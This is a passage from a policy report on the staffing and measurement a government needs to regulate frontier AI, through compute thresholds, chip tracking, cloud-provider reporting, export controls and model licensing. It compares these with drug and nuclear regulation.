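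So a regulator that wants to cover every model above a fixed level of ability should divide its threshold by 16 over three years, while one that wants to cover only the frontier should multiply it by 64 over the same period. Starting from the same number, they would end up with thresholds about a thousand times apart. The growth rates are rough and may not last, but at any plausible rates the first aim requires lowering the threshold and the second requires raising it. A regulator therefore has to know which aim it is serving before it can update the threshold.

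The EU seems to be targeting frontier models, since the European Commission reads "high-impact capabilities" as those of the most advanced models at the time. That reading suggests that the compute threshold should rise. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26, because 10^25 would cover too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They also recommended reviewing twice a year how many models the threshold covers, how capable the newest ones are, and how fast algorithms are improving. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, but in September 2026 Ansari still listed 10^25 as the threshold in force.

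The recommendation is somewhat circular. A threshold is supposed to reduce the need for regulatory capacity, but the researchers could not say where to set it without knowing how much capacity the regulator had. One reason for raising the threshold was to leave the regulator with a manageable number of models, so they had to ask how many it could realistically evaluate. The evidence for an update is also expensive. They say that experiments to measure algorithmic progress cost too much for most researchers, and ask whether the enforcement authorities could pay for some.

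The EU quickly changed another threshold, the one for deciding whether a model counts as general-purpose. Its consultation paper proposed 10^22 operations, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines. The final version, a few months later, used 10^23, because the smaller models among the Commission's examples turned out to be research projects by non-commercial groups. The change was easy because the threshold was only in guidelines. California's SB 1047 had no way to update its definitions except for an inflation adjustment, as Arnold and Bernardo point out. They expect thresholds to become obsolete by default, and warn that state agencies may lack the capacity or knowledge to revise them. They recommend that the law name a competent body to make updates, fund it, set regular review dates, and state the law's purpose so that the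 body can't stretch the law's scope.

A threshold that adjusts itself would avoid some of these problems. Erben and colleagues suggest setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. But the regulator would need to know how much compute that run used, and Erben and colleagues say that only DeepSeek, among the companies making reasoning models, had shared detailed information about its training methods and compute.

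### Objections to counting compute at all

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) disputes the link between compute and risk on two grounds. First, more compute doesn't always make a more capable model. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, did worse than Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion. Second, more capability doesn't always mean more risk, because a model's training data, safety work and uses also matter. Cohere also expects developers to game the threshold and regulators to spend their time on the wrong models. Cohere is an AI developer, so it has an interest in where the threshold is set, but its examples are real.

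The Falcon example is weaker than it seems. Compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters, so a small model trained on a lot of data can still use a lot of compute. Better algorithms and data account for much of the rest, and they are a reason to keep the threshold up to date. Arnold and Bernardo add that governments set thresholds even though every one is a little arbitrary, including a speed limit of 65 miles per hour. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but reply that better proxies, such as tests of a model's capabilities, are much harder to measure and mostly come too late to serve as a first filter.

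*Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) proposes judging a model by how people use it and whether its training data suits that use. A small model in a hospital may do more harm than a huge one in a research laboratory. The paper proposes that developers disclose where their data came from, what it covers and how old it is. An industry body or CAISI would rate models for particular uses, and auditors would check the ratings.

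This might well be a better guide to everyday harms, but it would need far more people than a compute threshold does, to judge medical data for medical uses and legal data for legal ones, and to judge them again as the ratings expire. Frazier and Reddie acknowledge that it would take substantial investment and expert participation, and they would keep compute as a possible trigger for closer scrutiny. Cohere's main alternative, covering the models that score in the top few percent on regularly updated benchmarks, would also need people to choose the benchmarks, run them, and stop developers from training on the answers.

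### Thresholds by revenue or spending

A law can also sort companies instead of models, or sort both. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and imposes heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. SB 1047 would have combined its compute threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million.

| Trigger | What officials must establish | Who has the evidence | What it can miss |
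|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The size of the run, and what counts towards it | The developer, and in part its cloud company | Distilled models and heavy run-time use |
| Cost of a training run | Chip-hours and a fair price for them | The developer's accounts and cloud bills | The same models, and runs that become cheaper |
| Total spending on AI | Which of a group's costs are for AI | The group's accounts | A small company with an efficient method |
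| Revenue | The group's annual sales | Its accounts and the tax authority | A well-funded developer that sells little |

A revenue threshold is the easiest for an AI regulator to apply, because accountants and tax officials already measure revenue. Nobody has to decide whether discarded training examples count, and the rule still applies if a company distils a model or uses more compute at run time. But many companies with large revenues train no advanced models, so the regulator would need a second test to identify frontier developers. The threshold can also miss a new company with billions from investors and hardly any customers. Officials would have to trace ownership too, or a developer could avoid the threshold by moving its training to a subsidiary with no sales.

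Spending is closer to what matters, but harder to measure. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example ran for 12 million chip-hours, which would cost $24 million at $2 an hour and $48 million at $4. A company that owns its chips pays neither price, so the law has to specify one. SB 1047 would have used average market prices for cloud computing. A threshold based on total AI spending avoids pricing each run and includes experiments and run-time compute, but someone must decide which salaries and data centres count as AI spending. Accountants can do this work, and governments can hire them more easily than machine-learning engineers.

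Arnold and Bernardo prefer compute thresholds to thresholds based on the developer, at least for now, because compute tracks risk and is clear and measurable. They are probably right about risk, but revenue is easier to measure in any country with a working tax authority, and its advantage grows as the definition of training compute gets more complicated. A government with few technical staff could use revenue or total AI spending to decide which companies to watch, and ask only those companies for their compute figures. It would miss some newcomers but have far fewer figures to check.

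## What it takes to track chips and cloud customers

A compute threshold works only if the regulator learns about the training run, and so far regulators mostly rely on developers to tell them. Tracking hardware could give them another source, because a frontier run needs tens of thousands of specialised chips that somebody has to sell or rent out. The supply chain is also narrow. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many of its steps involve only one to three companies, whereas each item on the main international control list for nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

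### Registers and location checks

A chip register would work much like a vehicle register. The maker gives each advanced chip a unique number, the buyer reports who owns it and where it is, and each resale updates the entry. Officials then compare the entries with the chips at the reported location. If chips are missing, officials can demand an explanation or stop the owner from buying more. Belfield would start with the numbers and the register and add random audits later.

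The data system would be large but not unusual. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the research institute Epoch AI, measures computing power in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. It estimates that 660,000 of them were about 3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. That implies a total of around 22 million, which is fewer than the number of vehicles registered in many countries.

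Inspecting sites takes more people than running the data system, but inspectors can check a random sample of the registered chips instead of counting them all. If 5 percent of the chips registered at a site are missing, a sample of 59 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip, since 1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95. If only 0.5 percent are missing, the sample has to be about 600 for the same chance. The work therefore depends on the number of sites and the smallest loss inspectors need to detect, and hardly at all on the size of each site. Inspectors still need access to the building, and a sample of registered chips can't reveal unregistered ones.

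A chip company and journalists, not a government, have already made a comparison like this in Malaysia. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but nobody has proved it, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

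Location verification would replace some visits with a timed electronic check. Each chip would hold a secret key. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least about 45 milliseconds to answer a server there.

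A fast reply is good evidence of where the chip is, but a slow one may only mean that the network is busy. A chip that doesn't reply may be smuggled, broken, or kept offline for security. An official has to decide which cases to pursue, and if the chip seems to be abroad, another government has to agree to look. Belfield also expects auditors to check that nobody has tampered with the location feature, so this method reduces visits but doesn't end them.

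A chip's location does not show who is using it. A company in Shanghai can rent a chip that stays in Malaysia, and probably only the cloud provider will know who the user is.

### What cloud providers can do

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using compute providers as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. The term covers cloud companies and developers that run their own data centres. Governments already use banks this way to combat money laundering, and airlines to check passengers' identities. A compute provider would protect models from theft, record how much compute each customer uses, verify some of the information customers give, and cut off customers that break the rules.

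Suppose a customer asks to rent a large cluster. The provider identifies the customer and its owners. The provider's billing records show how many chips the customer rents and for how long, which puts an upper limit on the compute available for training. If that amount could exceed the threshold, the provider reports it, and an official checks whether the customer has declared a training run of that size. If it hasn't, the official has a reason to investigate. Few customers would need these checks, because by one estimate a run of 10^26 operations takes about 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days.

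Cloud providers already have most of the data, and patterns of chip activity and network traffic help distinguish training from everyday use of a finished model. These patterns change as developers change their methods, so the people interpreting them have to keep up. Providers can't tell whether a developer ran a particular safety test unless they look at its code and data, which their contracts generally forbid. "Confidential computing", in which the hardware proves one fact about a computation and keeps the rest secret, might eventually solve this, but in 2024 nobody had fully validated it for the purpose.

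A developer could also split a run. If it rented 60,000 chips for 30 days from each of three providers in turn, each provider would see about a third of 10^26 operations and none would see a reportable run. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers share information with each other and watch the rate of use as well as the total, since very few customers rent 60,000 chips at once. A government office could collect the reports and add them up, but it would need a data system and a reliable way to identify companies, so that three subsidiaries of one developer don't look like three small customers.

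President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required owners to report any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, and the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. The cluster threshold was too high to catch every relevant site. A cluster of 60,000 H100s, at roughly 10^15 operations per second each, could train a reportable model but would reach only 6 × 10^19. The order also required developers to report their safety tests and training compute, but it gave no method for verifying the reports.

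### Who checks the providers

If providers did all this, a government would need far fewer engineers of its own. Heim and colleagues still want the government to oversee providers through spot checks, investigations and perhaps licences, with a central authority in the Commerce Department. They say that this would probably take more government capacity, and that it would probably also take new legislation because existing powers mostly reach foreign customers and cannot support continuous checks on American ones.

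A provider has a reason to be lenient with customers, because they pay it. This conflict of interest is much worse when the provider and the developer are the same company or close partners. Google trains models in its own data centres, and in 2024 OpenAI had close financial ties with Microsoft, as Anthropic did with Amazon. Heim and colleagues say that such companies have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They suggest more outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers, and rules to keep providers independent of their customers.

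The proposal works best for a start-up that rents computing power from a company with no stake in its success. The companies a government most wants to watch are the least likely to do this, which is a serious limit. To check Google's reports, an official would have to compare them with something else, such as its chip purchases or the electricity its data centres use. Belfield mentions an easier way, in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't answer in time, it may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so the company's secrets are safe, but someone still has to follow up each missed reply.

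The decision to stop a run also has to stay with the government. A provider can easily cut off a customer, but at $2 per chip-hour, 60,000 idle chips cost about $2.9 million a day. A developer that loses that much will appeal, and officials will need enough evidence to defend the decision.

Cloud providers could do most of the measuring, but the government would still need auditors, a few engineers, lawyers, and an office to combine the reports. That team might be small, since only a handful of companies run clusters this large.

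### US export control as a test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, already tries to track advanced chips when they leave the country. It controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. If a sale needs a licence, the exporter applies, and BIS reviews the application with other departments. After a shipment, an officer posted at an American embassy may visit the buyer to check whether the chips are there. If they aren't, agents investigate, and BIS can impose a fine or prosecutors can bring charges. The visit is the hardest step because it requires a nearby officer and the host country's cooperation.

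BIS has more money for this than it used to. Its enforcement unit had $87 million in fiscal year 2025, according to testimony by the official who runs it (Peters 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee that the unit has $122 million and 299 positions for 2026, and that the administration has asked for $301 million and 669 positions for 2027 (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). Kessler also wants to raise the number of enforcement officials abroad from 25 to 65, and there were only 12 in June 2025 (Axios 2025, *BIS head defends budget hike request*). The request for the whole bureau is $450 million, up from $235 million, and includes 290 more enforcement agents (Mondaq, *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*). The request may not succeed, though. For 2026 the administration asked for $303 million and the bureau got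 $235 million.

These officials police a very wide range of goods. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025* lists 1,840 checks on buyers in 73 countries, 1,786 of them after shipment. Officers at embassies did about 88 percent of all the checks, or roughly 1,600. If there were 12 officers all year, each did about 135, or two to three a week. An audit by the Commerce Department's internal watchdog found that the checks in China and Hong Kong reach less than 1 percent of the items exported there each year (Commerce Department OIG 2026).

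That low rate matters more now that some advanced chips can go to China legally. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, if the deal meets conditions including customer checks and safeguards against remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Someone has to check whether companies meet those conditions, and much of the evidence will be in China.

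### How many chips get through

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI compute. In a working paper, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, extrapolated from known cases to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS 2025).

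Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways. One scaled up the number of chips in known cases to account for undetected ones. The other multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each one sells. The medians, about 530,000 and 700,000, are reassuringly close, but neither method is solid. The first depends on the share of smuggling that is detected, which might be from 10 to 80 percent. The central guess of about 25 percent draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second borrows much of its method from CNAS, so the two organisations' estimates aren't independent. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's table of alleged diversions.

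In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through Southeast Asia. That amount is about twenty times the enforcement unit's annual budget. Peters also pointed to indictments and arrests over AI chips in Texas and Florida. According to BIS, total indictments rose from 112 in 2024 to 162 in 2025, and its investigations led to 65 convictions in fiscal 2025. But these totals cover every kind of good. Those convicted include people who sent guns to Mexico and aircraft parts to Venezuela, and one who filed false papers for a stolen-vehicle ring. Indictments could also have risen because there was more smuggling.

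Lindvall and Teorell's inequality, adjusted for the chance of being caught, helps to show why the smuggling continues. Suppose a smuggler buys $100 million of chips and resells them for $150 million to $200 million, roughly the markup that Epoch AI describes. The gain is $50 million to $100 million. According to Peters, the largest civil fine for a deal of this size is twice its value, or $200 million. If the authorities punish a quarter of such deals, the expected fine is $50 million, no more than the gain. If they punish one in ten, it is $20 million. The true rate is probably below a quarter, because Epoch AI's figure covers all smuggling that comes to light, punished or not. Prison is a stronger deterrent, and the Super Micro defendants face up to 20 years, but it deters only people the United States can arrest. Peters asked Congress for both higher fines and more money. The money seems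 more important, since it can pay for agents, who raise the chance of catching smugglers.

Staffing doesn't explain everything, and Peters and Kessler had a reason to stress how thinly their staff are spread, because they were asking for money. In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, complained that BIS had added no one to the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign companies, since October 2025. It had added 465 entries in 2023. Warren cited press reports that the bureau had declined to add more than 100 companies flagged as security risks. She is a political opponent of the administration, but CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) reports similar complaints from former officials, who allege failures to act on evidence of smuggling. If they are right, some of this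 is what Holland calls forbearance, which hiring more agents won't fix.

### What this shows about tracking at home

None of these figures measures how well the United States could track chips inside its borders. A sale from Nvidia to a data centre in Texas needs no export licence, so export control officials have no reason to record it.

Domestic tracking should be easier, partly because a domestic regulator could use search warrants. BIS has to pursue people who use shell companies in countries where its officers have no power to enter a building, and selling the smuggled chips isn't illegal in China. Large training runs are also harder to hide. Smugglers can succeed by moving a few hundred or a few thousand chips at a time, but a run of 10^26 operations needs about 60,000 H100s, which use tens of megawatts of electricity. A company would struggle to hide that from its power supplier or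 an inspector.

The export record is more discouraging about a register meant to track every chip. BIS has legal powers, experienced agents and only a few chip makers to deal with, yet the high end of the best public estimate of smuggled chips is more than five times the low end. A new register would have the same uncertainty about chips already sold. This may not matter much for finding frontier training runs, because officials could start with the largest data centres and ignore small losses. It matters a lot for keeping a few thousand chips away from a particular buyer.

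### Countries that host data centres or resell chips

Until recently, renting chips was a legal way around the export rules. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). That changed on 19 November 2026 with a new rule, which requires exporters to get a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores just under 16,000, so the threshold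 equals about 760 H100s.

That is about one-eightieth of the cluster needed for a run of 10^26 operations. A data centre operator therefore has to investigate many more customers than it would under a rule aimed only at frontier training, and trace each one to its ultimate parent. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS took 62 days on average to process an application in 2025. At that pace, an operator has four weeks to prepare its application.

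BIS staff must also enforce a rule written outside the bureau. BIS (2026) announced that the text came from the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for buyers based in the United States. The case for including Malaysia rests partly on trade statistics. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but differences in how customs services record goods that pass through a third country could account for some of it.

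A government in Malaysia's position could investigate that gap without knowing anything about frontier models. It would need customs officers who can tell an AI server from an ordinary one, and someone to compare its records with China's. To control the chips properly, it would have to do more:

- record the serial numbers of advanced chips as they enter
- inspect data centres to see that the chips are still there
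- make operators identify foreign customers and their parent companies
- check shipments that leave, including those only passing through its ports
- answer questions from the country that made the rule, and let its officers visit

This is mostly work for customs officers and auditors, but it costs money, and much of the security benefit goes to the United States. Host countries also have a reason to be lax about inspections, because data centres bring investment. Heim and colleagues warn that some countries may compete by offering lighter rules, as Ireland did with low corporate taxes. They suggest an international body like the one that sets anti-money-laundering standards, and perhaps a club whose members get advanced chips only if they supervise their use. Host countries would then have a reason to pay for inspectors.

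The United States has treated the United Arab Emirates differently from Malaysia. According to Warren's letter, BIS recently changed the country's status so that G42, an Emirati AI company, can buy advanced chips without a licence, despite concerns about diversion to China. BIS says its partnership with the UAE includes strong security conditions. The change spares BIS from reviewing each sale to G42 but also removes its chance to refuse one. The arrangement now depends on who inspects G42's data centres and whether they would report missing chips to Washington.

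## What it takes to license AI models

Thresholds and chip registers help a government find the companies that train large models. Licensing takes more work, because it bans models by default and requires officials to judge whether to allow each one.

### Licences and weaker rules

The easiest way to recognise a licence is to ask what happens if officials do nothing.

| Arrangement | What the developer does | If officials do nothing | What officials need |
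|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Enters its details on a list | It carries on | A form and a database |
| Notification | Reports a model or a training run, and sometimes waits | It goes ahead | People who can spot a reason to step in |
| Voluntary pre-release testing | Lends officials the model | It releases the model | Testers, and the developer's goodwill |
| Veto | Nothing, until officials object | It goes ahead | Evidence that justifies stopping it |
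| Licence | Applies, with evidence of safety | It has to wait | Reviewers who can reach a decision |

American drug law uses both notification and licensing. A company that wants to test a new drug on people notifies the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may start after 30 days unless the agency stops it. To sell the drug, the company needs the FDA's approval. If the FDA lost half its reviewers, more bad trials would probably go ahead, while good drugs would reach patients later. A staff shortage therefore makes a notification rule too lenient and a licensing rule too slow, unless the agency starts approving applications unread to avoid delays.

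It can be hard to tell which arrangement a country has. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Yet *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a new licensing bill as "in effect formalizing" what the Trump administration already does. If that is right, developers already wait for approval that no law requires.

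### The proposals in Washington

That bill is the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It is one of three serious frontier AI bills in Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but only MONITOR would require approval before every release of an advanced model. Private verifiers would test each model, and officials would decide whether to approve its release.

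The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. This is closer to a veto than to a licence, but it would need more public employees than MONITOR because officials would run the tests. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, could also enforce limits on how fast companies' models gain capabilities, so its staff would have to measure that growth. Most of the measures would start after 18 months, which leaves little time to write the standards and hire the evaluators, though Hashim and colleagues call it a very long wait given the pace of AI.

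Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would license verifiers rather than AI models. This would still leave officials with a lot of work under the bill's July version, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced and Trahan has since revised. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write three sets of rules. The Under Secretary would then license the verifiers, keep a register of developers and receive incident reports. Only "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a verifier. A company that spent $20 billion on AI but had almost no revenue would therefore not need one.

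Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and officials would have to decide within that time whether to use the blocking power.

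Staffing gets much less attention in these proposals. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the July bill creates the Under Secretary's job in a single line of its definitions. The bill's official summary lists no clause on funding, hiring or pay. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, the SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise "strong government oversight and due process" but don't mention staff or money.

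The Great American AI Act, the June draft that preceded FRONTIER, was more specific. It would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, plus verifiers' licence fees, according to ArcaMax. CAISI could also have hired "critical technical experts" at higher pay. But its powers would have ended after three years, making it harder to recruit people from secure jobs, and Congress would still have had to appropriate the money separately. A House committee also approved a separate bill in June to write CAISI into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

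Whatever the bill, a licence protects the public only if five things are true:

- a standard exists to judge models against
- reviewers can judge the evidence
- they can decide in time
- a refusal survives political pressure and the courts
- somebody watches the model after approval

### A standard to judge against

The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines an acceptable level of risk mitigation as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The principle is reasonable, but to apply it a reviewer would have to estimate how likely the model is to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, and there is no agreed way to do that.

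Nuclear reviewers are better off than reviewers of AI models because those at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can compare a design's estimated frequency of core damage with a benchmark of one in 10,000 per reactor per year. The estimate is uncertain, but engineers know how to make it and argue about it. Drug reviewers look for "substantial evidence" from well-controlled trials that a drug works. Congress added that test in 1962, more than twenty years after it first required companies to show the FDA that new drugs were safe. So a regulator can start with a partial standard and improve it.

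In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist and historian of the FDA, and his co-author Ezell doubt that approval regulation would carry over easily to frontier AI. They define it as a required minimum of experiments combined with a government licence that depends on the results. A drug is a fixed molecule, but an AI model is harder to define as a product because developers keep changing it and other companies build on it. Some of the possible harms are so poorly understood that nobody can estimate their probability, and harm can spread far beyond the person who uses the model. Carpenter and Ezell expect better testing methods, and experience with lighter rules, to remove some of these difficulties, and they don't conclude that licensing is impossible.

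This makes the order of events important, as the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out in its review of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law. If a licensing law takes effect before its standard exists, officials must either refuse every model or approve models on criteria they improvise.

### Reviewers and time

How many reviewers would a licensing office need? No public body has published a figure for frontier models, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose that developers submit 20 models a year, and that ten people spend 12 weeks on each. That comes to

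20 × 10 × 12 = 2,400 person-weeks

If a full-time reviewer works 45 weeks a year, the office needs about 53 reviewers. That is about 50% more than the 36 people in the evaluation unit of the EU's AI Office, and it doesn't include lawyers, managers, security staff or the people who write the standards.

Updates can matter more than new models. Suppose each of the 20 models gets four updates a year that also need approval.

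| What officials review | Person-weeks a year | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 new models only | 2,400 | 53 |
| Also 80 updates, each taking 3 people 2 weeks | 2,880 | 64 |
| Also 80 updates, each taking 5 people 6 weeks | 4,800 | 107 |
| Also 80 updates, each reviewed like a new model | 12,000 | 267 |

The clause that defines which changes require a new review can therefore make the office five times larger without the legislature noticing. The July FRONTIER text defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a company deploys a model, such as a new feature, that makes a new risk assessment necessary. That definition is nearly circular, and the bill leaves the Under Secretary to write the criteria. The FDA avoids some of this work for medical devices that use AI by letting a company submit a plan of future changes along with the device. Changes that follow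 the approved plan don't need another application. This works when the company can predict what an update will do, which frontier developers often can't.

Averages also don't account for queues. Fifty-three reviewers are enough for five teams of ten, so if eight developers apply in the same week, three of them wait 12 weeks for a team and get their answers after 24. Amodei's 60 to 90 days is about 8.5 to 13 weeks, so even without a queue, a 12-week review would fit only at the upper end.

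Money looks like the smaller problem. If each reviewer costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, 53 reviewers would cost about $16 million a year, or $800,000 per application. The FDA charged about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2026 to review a new drug application with clinical data. A frontier developer could easily afford such a fee, though Congress would have to let the office keep the money and pay salaries above the usual federal caps. Even the office of 267 would cost about $80 million a year, less than the June draft would have authorised.

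The FDA's history suggests that fees can speed up licensing. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees to pay for reviewers, in exchange for deadlines. The median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to the Government Accountability Office. The FDA now aims to finish a standard review in ten months and a priority review in six, after a 60-day check that the application is complete. Its drug centre had more than 5,000 employees before the government cut jobs in 2025, and approved 50 novel drugs in 2024. The centre also handles generic drugs, inspections and side effects, so these figures don't show how many staff each approval requires, but they suggest that much of a licensing agency's work lies outside the decisions that people read about.

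*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) reported that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff challenged the data and the researchers published corrected figures, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

The NRC is slower. It has roughly 2,800 staff, recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and bills applicants a little over $300 per hour of review. NuScale applied to certify a small reactor design at the end of 2016, after putting more than $500 million and two million hours of labor into the application, by its own account. NRC staff accepted the application in March 2017 and finished the safety review in August 2020, and the certification became final in 2023. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows fourfold each year. At that rate, the largest AI training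 runs would grow more than a hundredfold during a safety review as long as NuScale's, and about threefold during the ten months that the FDA sets as its standard target.

An AI regulator could copy these agencies' fees and staffing but not their timetable. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares slow-moving political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a day to say hello. A 12-week review would be quick for a government, and no agency has shown it can review a product this complicated in that time.

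### Refusals

In September 1960 the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, was new to the FDA, which had seven full-time and four part-time doctors reviewing drugs. Under the law at the time, a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey repeatedly ruled the application incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. The company contacted the agency about 50 times to complain or press for a decision. It withdrew the application in 1962, after doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects.

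The thalidomide case is encouraging because a tiny staff held out against a determined company. But Kelsey didn't have to prove that the drug was dangerous, because the company hadn't supplied evidence that it was safe. Similarly, in January 2022 the NRC turned down the start-up Oklo's application to build a small reactor, saying that Oklo had not provided enough information about possible accidents. To refuse an application on these grounds, reviewers need to know what a complete one contains, which is less than they would need to know to show that a product will do harm.

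The July FRONTIER bill puts the burden of proof on the government instead. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", and would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. The developer could then go to a federal court in Washington. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and each renewal would need a fresh finding. Keeping a dangerous model off the market for a year would therefore mean making the case about four times. No other federal body could restrict a model on those grounds. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, but that penalty matters only if officials can assemble the evidence needed to issue the order.

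This protects developers from arbitrary decisions, and some such protection is necessary. But a veto can also need stronger evidence and better experts each time officials use it than a licence does, even though it looks like a lighter rule. A licensing office would also have to defend its refusals in court. Judges can overturn a decision that lacks adequate reasons, and since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* ruling in 2024 they no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. A vague standard would therefore make the office's decisions harder both to reach and to defend.

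Political pressure is harder to write rules about. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) described CAISI as tiny, without a permanent leader, and reporting to the White House. CAISI had also stopped publishing its research. If such a body refused a licence to a company the president favoured, outsiders might never learn what its testers had found. Nobody would be sure that safety was the reason if it refused one to a company the president disliked.

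### After approval

The NRC keeps resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, who walk around the site and read its records every working day. The FDA collects reports of side effects because trials miss some. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a longer trial showed it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

AI models will also produce such surprises, since users find abilities that testers missed. A regulator would need people to monitor models after release and to check that each company runs the version it submitted. The evaluators that the SAFE AI Act would place inside companies could do this. Placing six at each of five companies would take 30 evaluators, plus any staff in a central office, though these numbers are again only illustrative.

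Revoking a licence works if the model runs on the company's own servers, because the company can switch it off. If the company has published the weights, thousands of people may have copies, and revoking the licence won't stop them from using the model. So a review of an open-weight release has to be right the first time. Unlicensed internal use is harder to detect than an unlicensed release, which anyone can see. Only the company's employees, or officials already in the building, can see that the company is using an unlicensed model for its own research.

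### China's filing system

China already reviews AI services before the public can use them. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must assess the service's safety and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Although this is called a filing, it works much like a licence, because a company normally waits for the CAC to accept it before opening the service to the public.

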